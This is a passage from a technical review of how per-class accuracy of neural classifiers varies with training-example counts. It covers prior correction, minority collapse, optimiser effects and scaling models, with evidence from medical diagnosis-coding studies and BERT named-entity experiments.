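The standard correction is logit adjustment. A logit is the raw score that a network computes for a class before converting scores to probabilities. The method subtracts the logarithm of each class's training share from its logit, so the model picks the class under which the evidence is most probable. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues show in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020) that, if the model's probabilities are accurate, this minimises the balanced error, which is the average of the per-class error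 rates. Neural networks' probabilities are often inaccurate, so Menon and colleagues multiply the subtracted term by a tunable factor. They also describe a version that builds the adjustment into the training loss.

With two classes, the correction is the same as a per-class cut-off. The classifier predicts a class with a prior of 1 in 1,000 when its probability exceeds 0.001 instead of 0.5. Recall in the table would then be 0.93 or 0.69 in every row, depending on d, and both the trend and the apparent threshold would disappear. This cut-off is best for balanced error, but it would produce so many more false alarms that, for d = 3 and R = 1,000, precision would fall from 75% to 1.4% and F1 from 0.33 to 0.03.

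If a threshold disappears after the correction, the model could already recognise the class, but the prior kept it from predicting that class. Usually the correction closes only part of the gap between common and rare classes. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested the correction together with a data-augmentation method on a version of the image dataset CIFAR-100 whose most common class had 100 times as many images as its rarest. Accuracy was 62.4% on the classes with many images and 26.1% on those with few. When the training procedure also sampled all classes equally often, accuracy fell to 48.7% on the classes with many images and rose to 31.4% on those with few, while overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

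Part of the remaining gap may come from the correction's assumptions. The correction requires a class's training examples to resemble its test examples, which is hard to ensure with few examples, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out. The network's effective prior may also differ from the class shares in the training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead estimates that prior from the average probability the model gives each class. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points in twelve comparisons on two long-tailed image datasets, so a misjudged prior seems to explain little of the gap.

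### Minority collapse

No cut-off can help if the network gives every rare class the same score. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) predicts that this happens when the classes are unequal enough in size. A classifier's last layer has one weight vector per class, and a class's score is the dot product of its vector with the features that the lower layers compute. The layer-peeled model replaces the lower layers with free variables, so each training example can have whatever features minimise the loss, within separate limits on the average squared lengths of the features and the weight vectors. These limits stand in for weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

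When all classes have the same number of examples, the best solution spreads the weight vectors as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/9. Fang and colleagues gave some classes R times as many examples as the others. As R grows, the vectors of the rare classes move closer together, and at a finite ratio R₀ they become identical, so the network gives all the rare classes the same probability for any input. This happens because common classes dominate the loss, and using the limited total length to separate their vectors reduces the loss more than separating the rare ones. R₀ is lower when the limits are tighter or there are fewer rare classes.

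The finite threshold is a numerical result, since the proof covers only the limit as R goes to infinity. Fang and colleagues confirmed the collapse in real networks, and the predicted ratio closely matched the observed one for VGG, a type of image network. ResNet-18, another image network, needed greater imbalance. With seven common and three rare classes, it collapsed fully at a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Those ratios left one training image per rare class on CIFAR-10 and two on FashionMNIST, so complete collapse may be uncommon in practice, although the vectors move closer together even at lower ratios.

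One of the experiments changed the rare classes' share of the training data without changing their number of images. Each rare class kept five or six training images while each common class grew from the same number to 1,000 times as many. Accuracy on the rare classes fell. Collapse cannot fully explain the drop, because the networks also mistook many rare-class images for common classes, as the prior-odds argument predicts.

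In the layer-peeled model, copying every rare example ten times has the same effect as collecting ten times as many. On FashionMNIST at R = 1,000, oversampling this way raised a VGG network's rare-class accuracy from 15–20% to 31–57%, depending on the number of common classes. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they come from the oversampling rate with the best test accuracy. The highest rate, 1,000 copies, was never the best, although in theory it should fully restore the balance. The theory describes the training optimum and does not cover generalisation to new images. It also assumes that the lower layers can give any example any features, that training runs nearly to the optimum, and that there are only two class sizes, whereas real long-tailed datasets have many.

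### Gradient descent and Adam

Training often stops long before the optimum, and rare classes may then lag because the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, fits them more slowly. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues illustrate this in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) with a simple problem in which each class has its own parameters. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error of class k by 1 − απ_k, where α is the step size and π_k is the class's share of the training examples. With α = 1, a class with a 10% share halves its error in seven steps, while one with a 0.01% share needs about 6,900. Using larger steps to compensate makes training unstable for the most common class.

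After t steps of gradient descent, the remaining error on a class with share π_k is about e^(−απ_k t). Gradient descent has therefore learned the classes with shares well above 1/(αt) and made little progress on those well below it. The fraction of the initial error removed rises from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold range of shares, which can look like a threshold on a logarithmic axis. Training for ten times as many steps moves this range to shares one-tenth as large.

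Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Kunstner and colleagues analyse sign descent, a simpler relative that uses only the sign of the gradient, so the share of training examples belonging to class k, π_k, cancels out. They prove that when all examples of a class are identical, the loss of class k falls in proportion to 1/(π_k t) under gradient descent, where t is training time. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on π_k.

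Their experimental results fit this analysis. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and grouped the words by frequency, with each group making up about a tenth of the data. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam improved on every group. They also added about 10,000 new classes with five images each to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images per class. Gradient descent learned the original ten classes and almost nothing about the new ones, which made up half of the data. Each step used all the data, so the failure wasn't caused by sampling rare examples too seldom.

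These results mainly concern training loss, although the GPT-2 model showed a similar pattern on validation text. A model can fit five examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. Imbalance alone does not always slow gradient descent. If the examples have almost nothing in common, gradient descent learns each of them independently and fits all classes quickly.

### How thresholds average into a smooth curve

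Suppose each item a model must learn has its own sharp threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000 examples. With n examples per item, the model learns a fraction (log10(n) − 1)/3 of the items, which is one third at 100 examples and two thirds at 1,000. This fraction rises linearly with log n, even though no single item improves gradually. In general, the average curve reflects how the thresholds are distributed. If most thresholds were near 300 examples, the curve would rise steeply there.

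The shape of the individual curves therefore has to be inferred from the scores of individual items rather than from their average. If each item jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold, half of the items would score 0 and half 1 at 316 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If every item instead followed the log-linear trend, all would score about 0.5, apart from test-sampling noise.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derives a smooth curve from the sharpest possible threshold. The learner memorises the label of every item it sees, so it errs only on items that are new to it. If item i turns up with probability θ_i, the expected error after n training examples is

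E_n = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n

If m items are equally frequent, the error falls exponentially, as about e^(−n/m). If frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^−(α+1), the error follows the power law n^(−β) with β = α/(1 + α). Halving the error then takes four times as much data when α = 1 and about 2,000 times as much when α = 0.1. Novikov notes that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work had independently arrived at the same formula. Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic for deep learning, since it cannot generalise to anything new, but thinks it captures a true reason for power laws.

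*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces memorised items with "quanta", indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge that a network either has or lacks. To learn a quantum, the network needs τ training examples that use it. In a dataset of D examples, a quantum with frequency p_k occurs about Dp_k times, so the network learns all quanta for which Dp_k is at least τ. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks as D^(−α/(α+1)), the same exponent as Hutter's.

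Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks of very different frequencies. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The average loss followed a power law as the amount of data grew, while individual subtasks went from unlearned to learned over a narrow range. The evidence from real text is weaker. In Pythia, a family of language models of increasing size, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions rely on many quanta. Similarly, the learning curve for a diagnosis that doctors describe in twenty different ways could look gradual but consist of twenty small jumps.

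In both theories, the overall curve is smooth because items differ in frequency. All quanta need the same τ examples, so a plot of each quantum's score against its own training count would still show a step at τ. A log-linear trend in such a plot requires thresholds that differ between items. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) suggests why thresholds might differ. It studies artificial data generated by layers of rules and assumes that a network learns a rule once the rule's expected count exceeds v·m^(L−1), where v is the number of symbols, m the number of alternative rules per symbol and L the number of layers. Classes with a more complex structure would then have higher thresholds.

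Other successors to the quantization model describe learning differently. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same exponent in one of its regimes, but its model suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, so the exponent is not proof that learning happens in steps. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the choice of optimiser changes the order of magnitude of learning times. If skill frequencies fall as 1/k², the quantization model implies that the 100th skill takes 10,000 times as long to learn as the first. In the paper's "Domino" model, with an adaptive optimiser, the 100th skill takes only 100 times as long.

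### Two clusters of scores across seeds

The threshold may also differ between training runs. Suppose each run either learns a skill and scores 0.9 or misses it and scores 0.1, and the chance of learning it, q, rises smoothly with the number of training examples. The mean score, 0.1 + 0.8q, then rises smoothly too, even though every run scores either 0.1 or 0.9. The standard deviation between runs is 0.8·√(q(1 − q)), which is 0.17 at q = 0.05, peaks at 0.40 when half of the runs succeed, and returns to 0.17 at q = 0.95.

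Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the models' scores fell into a high cluster and a low cluster. As size increased, the mean accuracy rose fairly smoothly, while the most common score jumped. A researcher who trains one model per size may therefore see a jump, but with another seed may see it at a different size or see a smooth trend.

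The same group varied how much of a language model's training data came from one task. They reset the top layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times with different seeds and trained each copy on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all copies scored around 25% or higher. The loss at 10% also showed the two clusters, so the scoring rule had not created them. However, most of the jump came from learning the answer format, and the group did not train the models from scratch.

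Variance does not always fall again after the peak. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Even when all the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, models trained with some random seeds learned the wrong one, so more data of the same kind may not make every run succeed.

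### Predictions that differ between the accounts

Several of these accounts differ on how adding a million examples of other classes affects accuracy on the rare class. The prior-odds argument, minority collapse and slow gradient descent all predict that accuracy falls, because the rare class's share of the data shrinks. The quantization model predicts no change if the network has capacity to spare and trains on the data repeatedly, because the number of rare examples stays the same. The table gives a more specific prediction for each account. Several of the mechanisms can operate at once.

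| Account | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | The score jumps while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly, and longer answers have a sharper jump. |
| Prior odds | A new cut-off restores recall without any retraining. |
| Minority collapse | The model cannot tell rare classes from one another at any cut-off, and stronger weight decay makes this happen at a lower ratio. |
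| Slow gradient descent | The loss is high even on the rare class's own training examples, and more steps or a switch to Adam lowers it. |
| Averaged thresholds | Items with the same training count score either high or low, while their average rises smoothly. |
| Runs that learn or miss a skill | One class with fixed training data scores high with some seeds and low with others, even when measured by the loss. |

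## Observed per-class scores in medical coding and other text classifiers

Much of the evidence on how scores vary with the number of training examples comes from diagnosis coding. Hospitals already code patients' stays for billing and statistics, so researchers can get large labelled collections without paying for the labels, and they can count how many training documents have each code. A single trained model also gives them scores for thousands of codes, with training counts from one to tens of thousands. *Automatic ICD-10 Code Association* (2023) describes a typical collection of 56,014 French hospital documents with 6,160 different codes. About 60% of the codes have fewer than 10 examples, and about 10% have 100 or more.

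Plots made from such collections are observational. Nobody chose how many examples each code would have, and codes with different counts also differ in other ways, such as how clearly doctors describe the disease and how reliably coders record it.

### The reported threshold in synthetic notes

Cook and colleagues inferred their "frequency threshold effect" from a plot of this kind. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to read a clinical note and write out its codes. They used only synthetic notes to protect patients' privacy. For each note, they picked a diagnosis code at random and added other codes that could plausibly occur with it. A language model then wrote a matching note in the structure and style of a real document. To label the finished note, their software searched the ICD for codes that resembled each passage, and a language model chose among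 the candidates.

Cook and colleagues trained on 95% of the data and held out 5% for evaluation. Fine-tuning raised F1 for exact ICD-10 codes from 0.18 to 0.70. When a prediction only had to fall in the right category, such as type 2 diabetes with any complication or none, F1 was 0.86. For categories with at least ten test cases, the plot of category-level F1 against training count shows wide scatter at low counts and consistently high scores at high counts. Cook and colleagues interpret this pattern as "a frequency threshold effect rather than a linear relationship". They add that the remaining errors on low-frequency codes are more likely due to ambiguous documentation than to scarce data alone.

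Ruling out a straight line does not establish a threshold, because the scores could also follow a log-linear trend or a saturating curve. Cook and colleagues did not test whether a step fits their scores better than either of these curves.

Test noise could produce the same pattern without a threshold, since categories with more training examples probably have more test cases here too. Suppose true F1 follows a log-linear trend and is 0.80 for a category with 190 training examples and 0.90 for one with 1,900. If the smaller category has about 10 test cases and the larger one about 100, roughly 95% of measured scores would lie between 0.61 and 0.99 for the smaller category and between 0.86 and 0.94 for the larger one.

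The plot may not include any very rare classes. The held-out set has 761 charts, so a category with ten test cases occurs in about 1.3% of them. If these charts are the 5% that Cook and colleagues set aside, such a category has about 190 training examples, and the plot would not show any threshold at 20 or 50 examples. Each category also combines several codes, so a category with 190 examples can include codes with only a few.

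In this study, a code's training count depends on the random choice of starting codes and on which other codes seemed plausible beside them, rather than on how many patients have the disease, as it would in a hospital. Llama 3 was also pretrained on text about many of these diseases, as its F1 of 0.18 before fine-tuning suggests, so a category with few synthetic notes was not necessarily new to the model.

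There is some evidence that ambiguous documentation explains the low scores. The worst categories mostly concern patients' social circumstances, physical surroundings and functional limitations, which doctors often mention only indirectly. Average F1 was 0.77 for codes about social circumstances, compared with 0.87 for frailty and 0.86 for advanced illness. But this comparison does not control for the number of training examples, and a language model wrote both the ambiguous and the clear passages. A direct test would have several human coders label the same notes, then check whether, among categories with similar training counts, the model fails on those the coders disagree about.

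Cook and colleagues had clinical experts review the labels on 100 charts. Against the labels the experts accepted, exact-code recall was 0.86 and precision was 0.32. The experts could approve or reject existing labels but not add new ones, so a correct prediction counted as a false positive if the labelling process had missed that code. The experts also recorded why they rejected labels. Sorting those reasons by category and by the code's number of training examples would show more directly whether ambiguity explains the errors on rare codes.

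### Log-linear trends and plateaus

*DeepTag* (Nie, Zehnder and colleagues, 2018), an older study of veterinary notes, found a steadier relationship. It trained a recurrent neural network on 112,558 notes from Colorado State University's veterinary hospital to assign 42 broad disease codes from SNOMED-CT, an international clinical terminology. Across the codes, F1 rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of training examples.

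This trend seems to depend heavily on the rarer codes. The paper lists individual scores for 20 codes with between 1,280 and 36,108 training examples. For these codes, the correlation between F1 and the logarithm of the count is only 0.23, so the count accounts for about 5% of the variance in F1. The largest exception is autoimmune disease, which has the fewest examples of the 20 and an F1 of 0.81. Without it, the correlation is 0.45. Overall, F1 could therefore rise with the count among rare codes but depend on it much less among common ones.

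A 2023 study of the MIMIC hospital records by Joakim Edin and others found that F1 per code rises with the logarithm of the training count until about 100 examples and then plateaus, according to *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025).

Cheng and colleagues found no plateau at 100 examples, although they used the same training and test split of MIMIC. They trained language models to write out ICD-10 codes, either directly or as "semantic IDs", which are short sequences of symbols that start the same way for codes with related meanings. The table shows the micro-F1 of their smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters).

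| Training count | Number of codes | Micro-F1, direct codes | Micro-F1, semantic IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 11,279 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 11–50 | 2,711 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| 51–100 | 760 | 25.3 | 29.1 |
| 101–500 | 887 | 37.7 | 41.7 |
| Over 500 | 444 | 60.8 | 63.2 |

The score for direct codes rises by 12 points from the band just below 100 to the band just above it, and by another 23 points above 500. If we take the geometric midpoint of each band as its typical count, the gains between successive bands are about 14, 19 and 25 points per tenfold increase across the first four bands, so the rise is steeper than log-linear. The exact slopes are uncertain because most codes in a band probably lie near its lower end.

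A small generative model could need more examples than a classifier, which might explain the difference from the 2023 result. But Yock and colleagues also found continued gains with PLM-ICD, a leading classifier for this task. It scored a micro-F1 of 0.23 on codes with at most 100 training examples, 0.47 on those with 101 to 1,000, and 0.66 on those with more than 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups with the most examples, 0.44–0.51 and 0.63–0.68, do not overlap.

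The metric is a more likely explanation. Micro-F1 can keep rising when the few most common codes in each band score well, even if most codes stop improving after 100 examples. F1 also tends to be higher for classes that are common in the test set.

In a much larger study, *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives*, Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records from 1.8 million Danish patients and tested it on records from 270,000. Disease categories with fewer than 100 training examples scored notably worse than the rest, while those with more than 10,000 generally had a mean F1 above 0.6. The model never predicted 20.1% of the categories, most of them rare.

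The decision rule may explain why a group of categories with few training examples has an F1 of zero, though the pattern looks like the lower part of a threshold effect. Edin and colleagues used one cut-off for all categories and chose the value that gave the best micro-F1, which depends mainly on common diagnoses. Scores based on ranking patients by probability would show whether the model had learned anything about the rare categories.

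### Classes that differ in difficulty

F1 varies widely even among very common codes. All 50 codes in *ShifaMind* have more than 9,000 positive admissions, and their F1 ranges from 0.46 to 0.91. Z95.1, a code in the category for heart and blood-vessel implants and grafts, has the highest F1 and 11,267 admissions. Z87.891, a history of nicotine dependence, has 62,803 admissions and an F1 of 0.55. With so many cases, chance in the test set can explain little of this difference. The system applies a cut-off of 0.5 to every code, which may suit some codes better than others.

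A class can be hard to predict because it covers many different conditions. Nie and colleagues counted the subtypes, or more specific diagnoses, under each of their 42 codes. Digestive disorders include 694 subtypes, from gum disease to liver disease, and have an F1 of 0.72 despite 22,589 training examples. Disorders of blood-cell proliferation include only 22 subtypes and have an F1 of 0.91 with 7,294 examples. In a regression on training count and number of subtypes, codes with more subtypes had lower F1 at the same training count (p < 0.001). But the number of subtypes does not determine F1 on its own. Tumours have the most subtypes, 749, and also the most training examples, and their F1 is 0.91.

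*Acute stroke CDS* (Cutforth, Watson and colleagues, 2023) trained models to find 86 kinds of information, such as drugs, symptoms and earlier diagnoses, in the medical letters of Scottish stroke patients. A model's performance on an item was predicted better by "name regularity", the similarity of all the phrases that refer to that item, than by the number of training examples. Congestive heart failure, for example, may appear as "LVSD" or "cardiac decompensation", which have no words in common.

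This suggests that the number of training examples is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them. If fifty letters use the same drug name, they mostly repeat one pattern, and a model may need only a few of them. But when fifty letters describe heart failure in ten different ways, there are only about five examples of each wording.

The same study also compared models with human annotators, which helps separate the difficulty of an item from a lack of training data. The best system combined five models and reached a micro-F1 of 0.846 and a macro-F1 of 0.734. The annotators scored 0.847 and 0.839 against a consensus of the lead clinicians. Rare items lower the models' macro-F1 but hardly affect that of the annotators, who had medical training and a written guide with synonyms for each item. Most of the rare items were therefore not ambiguous to the annotators. This counts against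 ambiguous documentation as the main explanation for the models' lower scores on rare items in this dataset, though not necessarily in Cook and colleagues' notes.

How finely the classes are divided may also affect the trend. *Fine-tuning foundational models to code diagnoses from veterinary health records* (2024) used data from the same veterinary hospital as Nie and colleagues, but with SNOMED-CT codes at many levels of detail instead of 42 broad groups. It reported only a weak positive relationship between a code's frequency and how well the models predicted it, and many rare codes scored poorly. Narrow codes have fewer test cases, so sampling noise alone would weaken the relationship. They can also be harder to tell apart, since many closely resemble other codes.

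Having many training examples helps only if the test cases resemble them. Nie and colleagues also tested their network on 586 notes from a private practice in California, where vets used different abbreviations and saw different diseases. F1 for tumours fell from 0.91 to 0.38, even though tumours had the most training examples of any code. Only 7 of the 749 tumour subtypes in the university's data occurred at the private practice.

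### Missing and unreliable labels

Coders often leave out a diagnosis that is in the record, so a model's correct prediction of it counts as an error. A review of 32 studies, cited by Edin and colleagues, found a median accuracy of 80.3% for primary diagnosis codes, which give the main reason for treatment. Secondary diagnosis codes may be less accurate, because Danish hospitals had little financial reason to record them. Among categories with more than 1,000 training examples, mean F1 scores were above 0.7 for those recorded mainly as primary diagnoses and below 0.5 for those that were secondary in more than 80% of cases.

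Edin and colleagues checked whether missing labels could explain the low scores. For suicide attempts and self-harm, the model found only 21% of the 389 recorded cases at the standard cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 raised this to 65% and flagged another 917 patients without such a code. In a manual review of 50 of these 917 patients, 86% had been flagged correctly (95% Wilson interval 74% to 93%). An analysis of which words influenced the model showed that it relied on relevant passages, such as explicit mentions of suicide. It still gave the cases low probabilities, probably because coders had often omitted these codes in the training data.

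The same problem affects one of the most common diagnoses. Coders had recorded high blood pressure in 23,510 test cases, and the model flagged another 25,529. In a review of 50 of these additional cases, 74% had notes that explicitly mentioned the condition. If the sample is representative, coders recorded the condition in only about 55% of the cases whose notes mention it. A model that flagged all of these cases and no others would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.55 against the recorded labels, for an F1 of 0.71. This limit could be mistaken for a plateau in learning, but more examples with the same omissions would not raise it.

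MIMIC-III is also missing codes. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* estimates that coders missed up to 35% of cases for the most frequently assigned codes. If coders omit common background conditions more often than rare diseases that are the main reason for a hospital stay, the observed curve is flatter at high counts. If they instead miss rare diseases more often because they do not know the codes, the curve is steeper.

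*RuCCoD* (2025), a study of Russian health records, suggests that bad labels can be especially harmful for rare codes. The study trained one model on doctors' original codes and another of the same kind on codes that software had assigned from the text of the diagnoses, then tested both on records that clinicians had carefully checked. For the rarest tenth of codes with at least 15 test cases, the median F1 was about 0.1 with the original labels and 0.6 with the new ones. For the most common tenth, it rose from about 0.4 to 0.7. Relabelling also changed how many training examples each code had, so the improvement cannot be attributed to label quality alone. But the results show that rare codes can score almost as well as common ones, and that the gap depends on how the training data were labelled.

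### Larger models and different designs

The score at a given training count also depends on the model. In *MERLIN-DDx*, Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of four sizes to predict discharge diagnoses from what doctors knew when a patient arrived. This is harder than coding a finished discharge summary, which usually states the diagnoses. The training data covered 7,299 MIMIC-IV admissions, and the models had to predict only the first three characters of each code. Most models learned from the correct codes and from examples of step-by-step reasoning. Language models wrote these examples, and software checked their answers against a medical reference and the recorded diagnoses. The table gives the mean F1 per code, on a scale of 0 to 100, for codes grouped by training count.

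| Model | 100 or more | 10–99 | Under 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, reasoning and codes | 31.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| 8B, reasoning and codes | 32.4 | 15.3 | 3.6 |
| 14B, reasoning and codes | 37.5 | 21.4 | 7.5 |
| 32B, reasoning and codes | 40.1 | 23.3 | 9.6 |
| 32B, codes only | 37.0 | 17.9 | 7.3 |
| 32B, no fine-tuning | 26.3 | 13.2 | 5.7 |

The largest model scores 16 times as high as the smallest on the rarest codes, but only 1.3 times as high on the most common. In points, the gains are similar (9.0 and 8.5), and the largest gain is in the middle group (13.9). Even the best model scores below 10 on codes with fewer than ten examples. The figures come from one training run per model. When Frick and colleagues repeated the 8B run with different seeds, macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

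A model can also learn about a rare code from examples of related codes. The semantic IDs of Cheng and colleagues encourage this, because related codes share their first symbols. Shuffling the IDs among codes at random lowered overall micro-F1 by 2.6 points, which suggests that the benefit depends partly on related codes sharing symbols. Semantic IDs improved on direct codes by 3.0 to 4.1 points for codes with 11 to 500 examples, but by only 0.6 points for those with 1 to 10. Sharing seems to help most when a code has enough examples of its own to distinguish it from related codes.

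Many diseases have a code in both ICD-9 and ICD-10, so older records coded in ICD-9 can also provide extra examples of a disease without raising the count of its ICD-10 code. Adding ICD-9 records from MIMIC to the training data of an ICD-10 classifier raised micro-F1 on about 18,000 rare ICD-10 codes from 8.4 to 10.7, and macro-F1 on about 8,000 frequent codes from 27.9 to 29.9. The gains use different averages, so they are not directly comparable, but both show that counting only the examples labeled with a code understates the useful training data for it.

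Some systems assign codes without learning them from labelled summaries. In CodeSeeker, developed by Motzfeldt and colleagues, a language model looks up terms in the official alphabetical index of the ICD and checks the results against the coding rules, much as a human coder would. Yock and colleagues compared CodeSeeker with PLM-ICD on 150 MIMIC-IV summaries. They grouped summaries into three bands by how rare their rarest code was and drew 50 from each, because a random sample would have contained mostly common codes.

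| System | Up to 100 | 101–1,000 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without tools | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The lowest band includes codes with no training examples, which PLM-ICD cannot predict. With CodeSeeker, the gap between rare and common codes almost disappears. However, CodeSeeker has a serious weakness, unrelated to rarity, in coding injuries and their external causes. These require several consistent entries, for example for the injury, how it happened and where. On a separate set of 153 summaries with such codes, CodeSeeker scored between 0.01 and 0.03 in all three bands, while PLM-ICD scored between 0.26 and 0.44.

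Drawing equal numbers of summaries from each band gives more precise scores for rare codes, but it also makes these codes more common in the test set than they are in a hospital. In practice, their F1 would probably be lower and the F1 gap between rare and common codes would probably be wider.

### From comparing codes to adding examples

Scores from models that have not been fine-tuned are strong evidence that a code's training count is not the only cause of its score. Frick and colleagues grouped codes by their counts in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, the 32B model already scored 20.6 points higher on the most common group than on the rarest. After training on the codes alone, the gap was 29.7 points, so about two thirds of it existed beforehand. Claude Opus 4.6 without tools shows a similar gradient across counts in the MIMIC-IV training set, although Yock and colleagues did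 not train it on that set.

Scores could rise with the number of training examples per code even in a model that never trained on those examples. Diseases that are common in hospitals are probably also common in pretraining text. Doctors may describe them more clearly, or fewer other codes may resemble theirs. They are also more common in the test set, which raises F1. These factors would all make scores rise more steeply across codes than they would from collecting more examples. Missing labels for common background conditions would make the rise less steep, so the direction of the overall bias is uncertain.

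A regression can adjust only for the factors that researchers measure, as Nie and colleagues did for the number of subtypes. A plot across codes also shows each code at just one number of training examples. If scores jump at 100 examples, the codes above that point may be of a different kind from those below it. Individual codes may also have sharp thresholds at different counts even if the average rises smoothly.

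Observational data can still disprove general rules. The code for a history of nicotine dependence had a low F1 despite 60,000 examples, so that many examples do not guarantee a high score. The veterinary code for autoimmune disease reached an F1 of 0.81 with only 1,280 examples, and with about 64 test cases that score is unlikely to be mostly luck. The same data can also help a hospital predict which codes a system will handle badly, even if the reasons are unknown, provided that the hospital's patients and coding habits resemble those in the study.

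Training the same model on increasing amounts of data comes closer to measuring the effect of more examples, because it compares each code with itself. Edin and colleagues did this with six training sets and the same test patients. Macro-F1 was 25.6% with 50,000 patients, 26.3% with 100,000, 30.5% with 200,000, 41.0% with 500,000, 43.6% with one million and 47.3% with 1.8 million. Between successive sizes, the gains per doubling were 0.7, 4.2, 7.9, 2.6 and 4.4 points, so the scores neither level off nor rise steadily with each doubling. The steep rise between 200,000 and 500,000 patients might mean that many codes reached the count at which the model begins to predict them. With only one score per size, it might also reflect random variation between training runs.

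In that comparison, however, all categories gained examples together, and their shares of the data stayed about the same. Each category's improvement therefore reflects both its own extra examples and whatever the model learned about Danish medical language from the other records. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the number of examples of one class while keeping the rest of the training data fixed.

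## Experiments that vary the number of examples of one class

Researchers can measure how extra examples affect accuracy on a class by deleting most of its training examples, retraining the model and testing it on the same cases as before. The class's topic, the quality of its labels and the classes that resemble it stay the same at every training count, so they cannot explain a change in the score. The number of test cases also stays the same, so scores at low training counts cannot vary more just because there are fewer test cases.

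Deleting examples of one class lowers its share of the data as well as its count, unless the researchers shrink the other classes too. The score also depends on the random seed and on which examples remain, so a reliable curve needs several subsets and training runs at each count.

### A minimum of 25 sentences

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT for named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and classifying them by type. In CoNLL03, a dataset of news text, they deleted all but a fixed number of the training sentences that contained a location, then measured F1 for locations on the validation set. They repeated this with miscellaneous names, and with DNA and protein names in JNLPBA, a biomedical dataset.

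On CoNLL03, BERT needed at least 25 examples before it began to predict the reduced type. F1 then rose quickly and levelled off at around 100. On JNLPBA the minimum was almost 50, and the plateau began later. This is a strict threshold effect. If 25 and 100 examples mark 10% and 90% of the rise on CoNLL03, the exponent d in the S-shaped formula given earlier would be about 3.2, making the curve far steeper than a log-linear trend.

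BERT fitted the few remaining location sentences about as well as it fitted larger numbers of them, and it tended to learn them in earlier passes over the data. It therefore failed because it did not generalise to new sentences. This counts against slow gradient descent as the explanation, because slow gradient descent would also cause poor results on the rare class's training examples.

The exact position of the jump is less certain. Tänzer and colleagues counted sentences, and a sentence can contain several names. Deleting sentences also removed any people and organisations mentioned in them, so the rest of the data changed somewhat too. Their published training curves cover 5 to 95 sentences in steps of 20, so they would only narrow the start of learning to between 5 and 25 sentences. They do not report how many random seeds they used, so the position may also depend partly on chance.

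A learning curve for a whole dataset can easily miss a minimum this small. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) reports such a curve for a BERT-based recogniser trained on 500 to 5,000 sentences, in steps of 500. F1 rose rapidly up to 1,500–2,000 sentences and levelled off after about 2,500. An entity type that occurs in 5% of sentences would appear in 25 sentences at the first point on the curve.

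### How much of the minimum comes from the output layer

Tänzer and colleagues also replaced BERT's usual output layer with one that compares each word with an average example of every class. For each class k, their ProtoBERT averages the representations of some training examples into a prototype c_k. It then computes the probability that a word x belongs to the class from the distances d between the word's representation f(x) and the prototypes:

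P(k | x) = e^(−d(f(x), c_k)) / Σ_j e^(−d(f(x), c_j))

Words outside any name have no prototype, so the network learns one number to use as their distance. It counts a word as a name only if some prototype is closer than that distance.

With 15 location sentences, ProtoBERT's F1 for locations was 40 points higher than BERT's. Those sentences contained enough information to recognise many locations, so BERT's minimum of 25 is partly due to its output layer and training recipe. BERT caught up as the number of examples grew. On the full datasets, ProtoBERT scored 89.9 against BERT's 89.4 on CoNLL03, and 73.9 against 75.4 on JNLPBA. However, ProtoBERT's training also controlled the number of examples of rare and common types in each step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the output layer.

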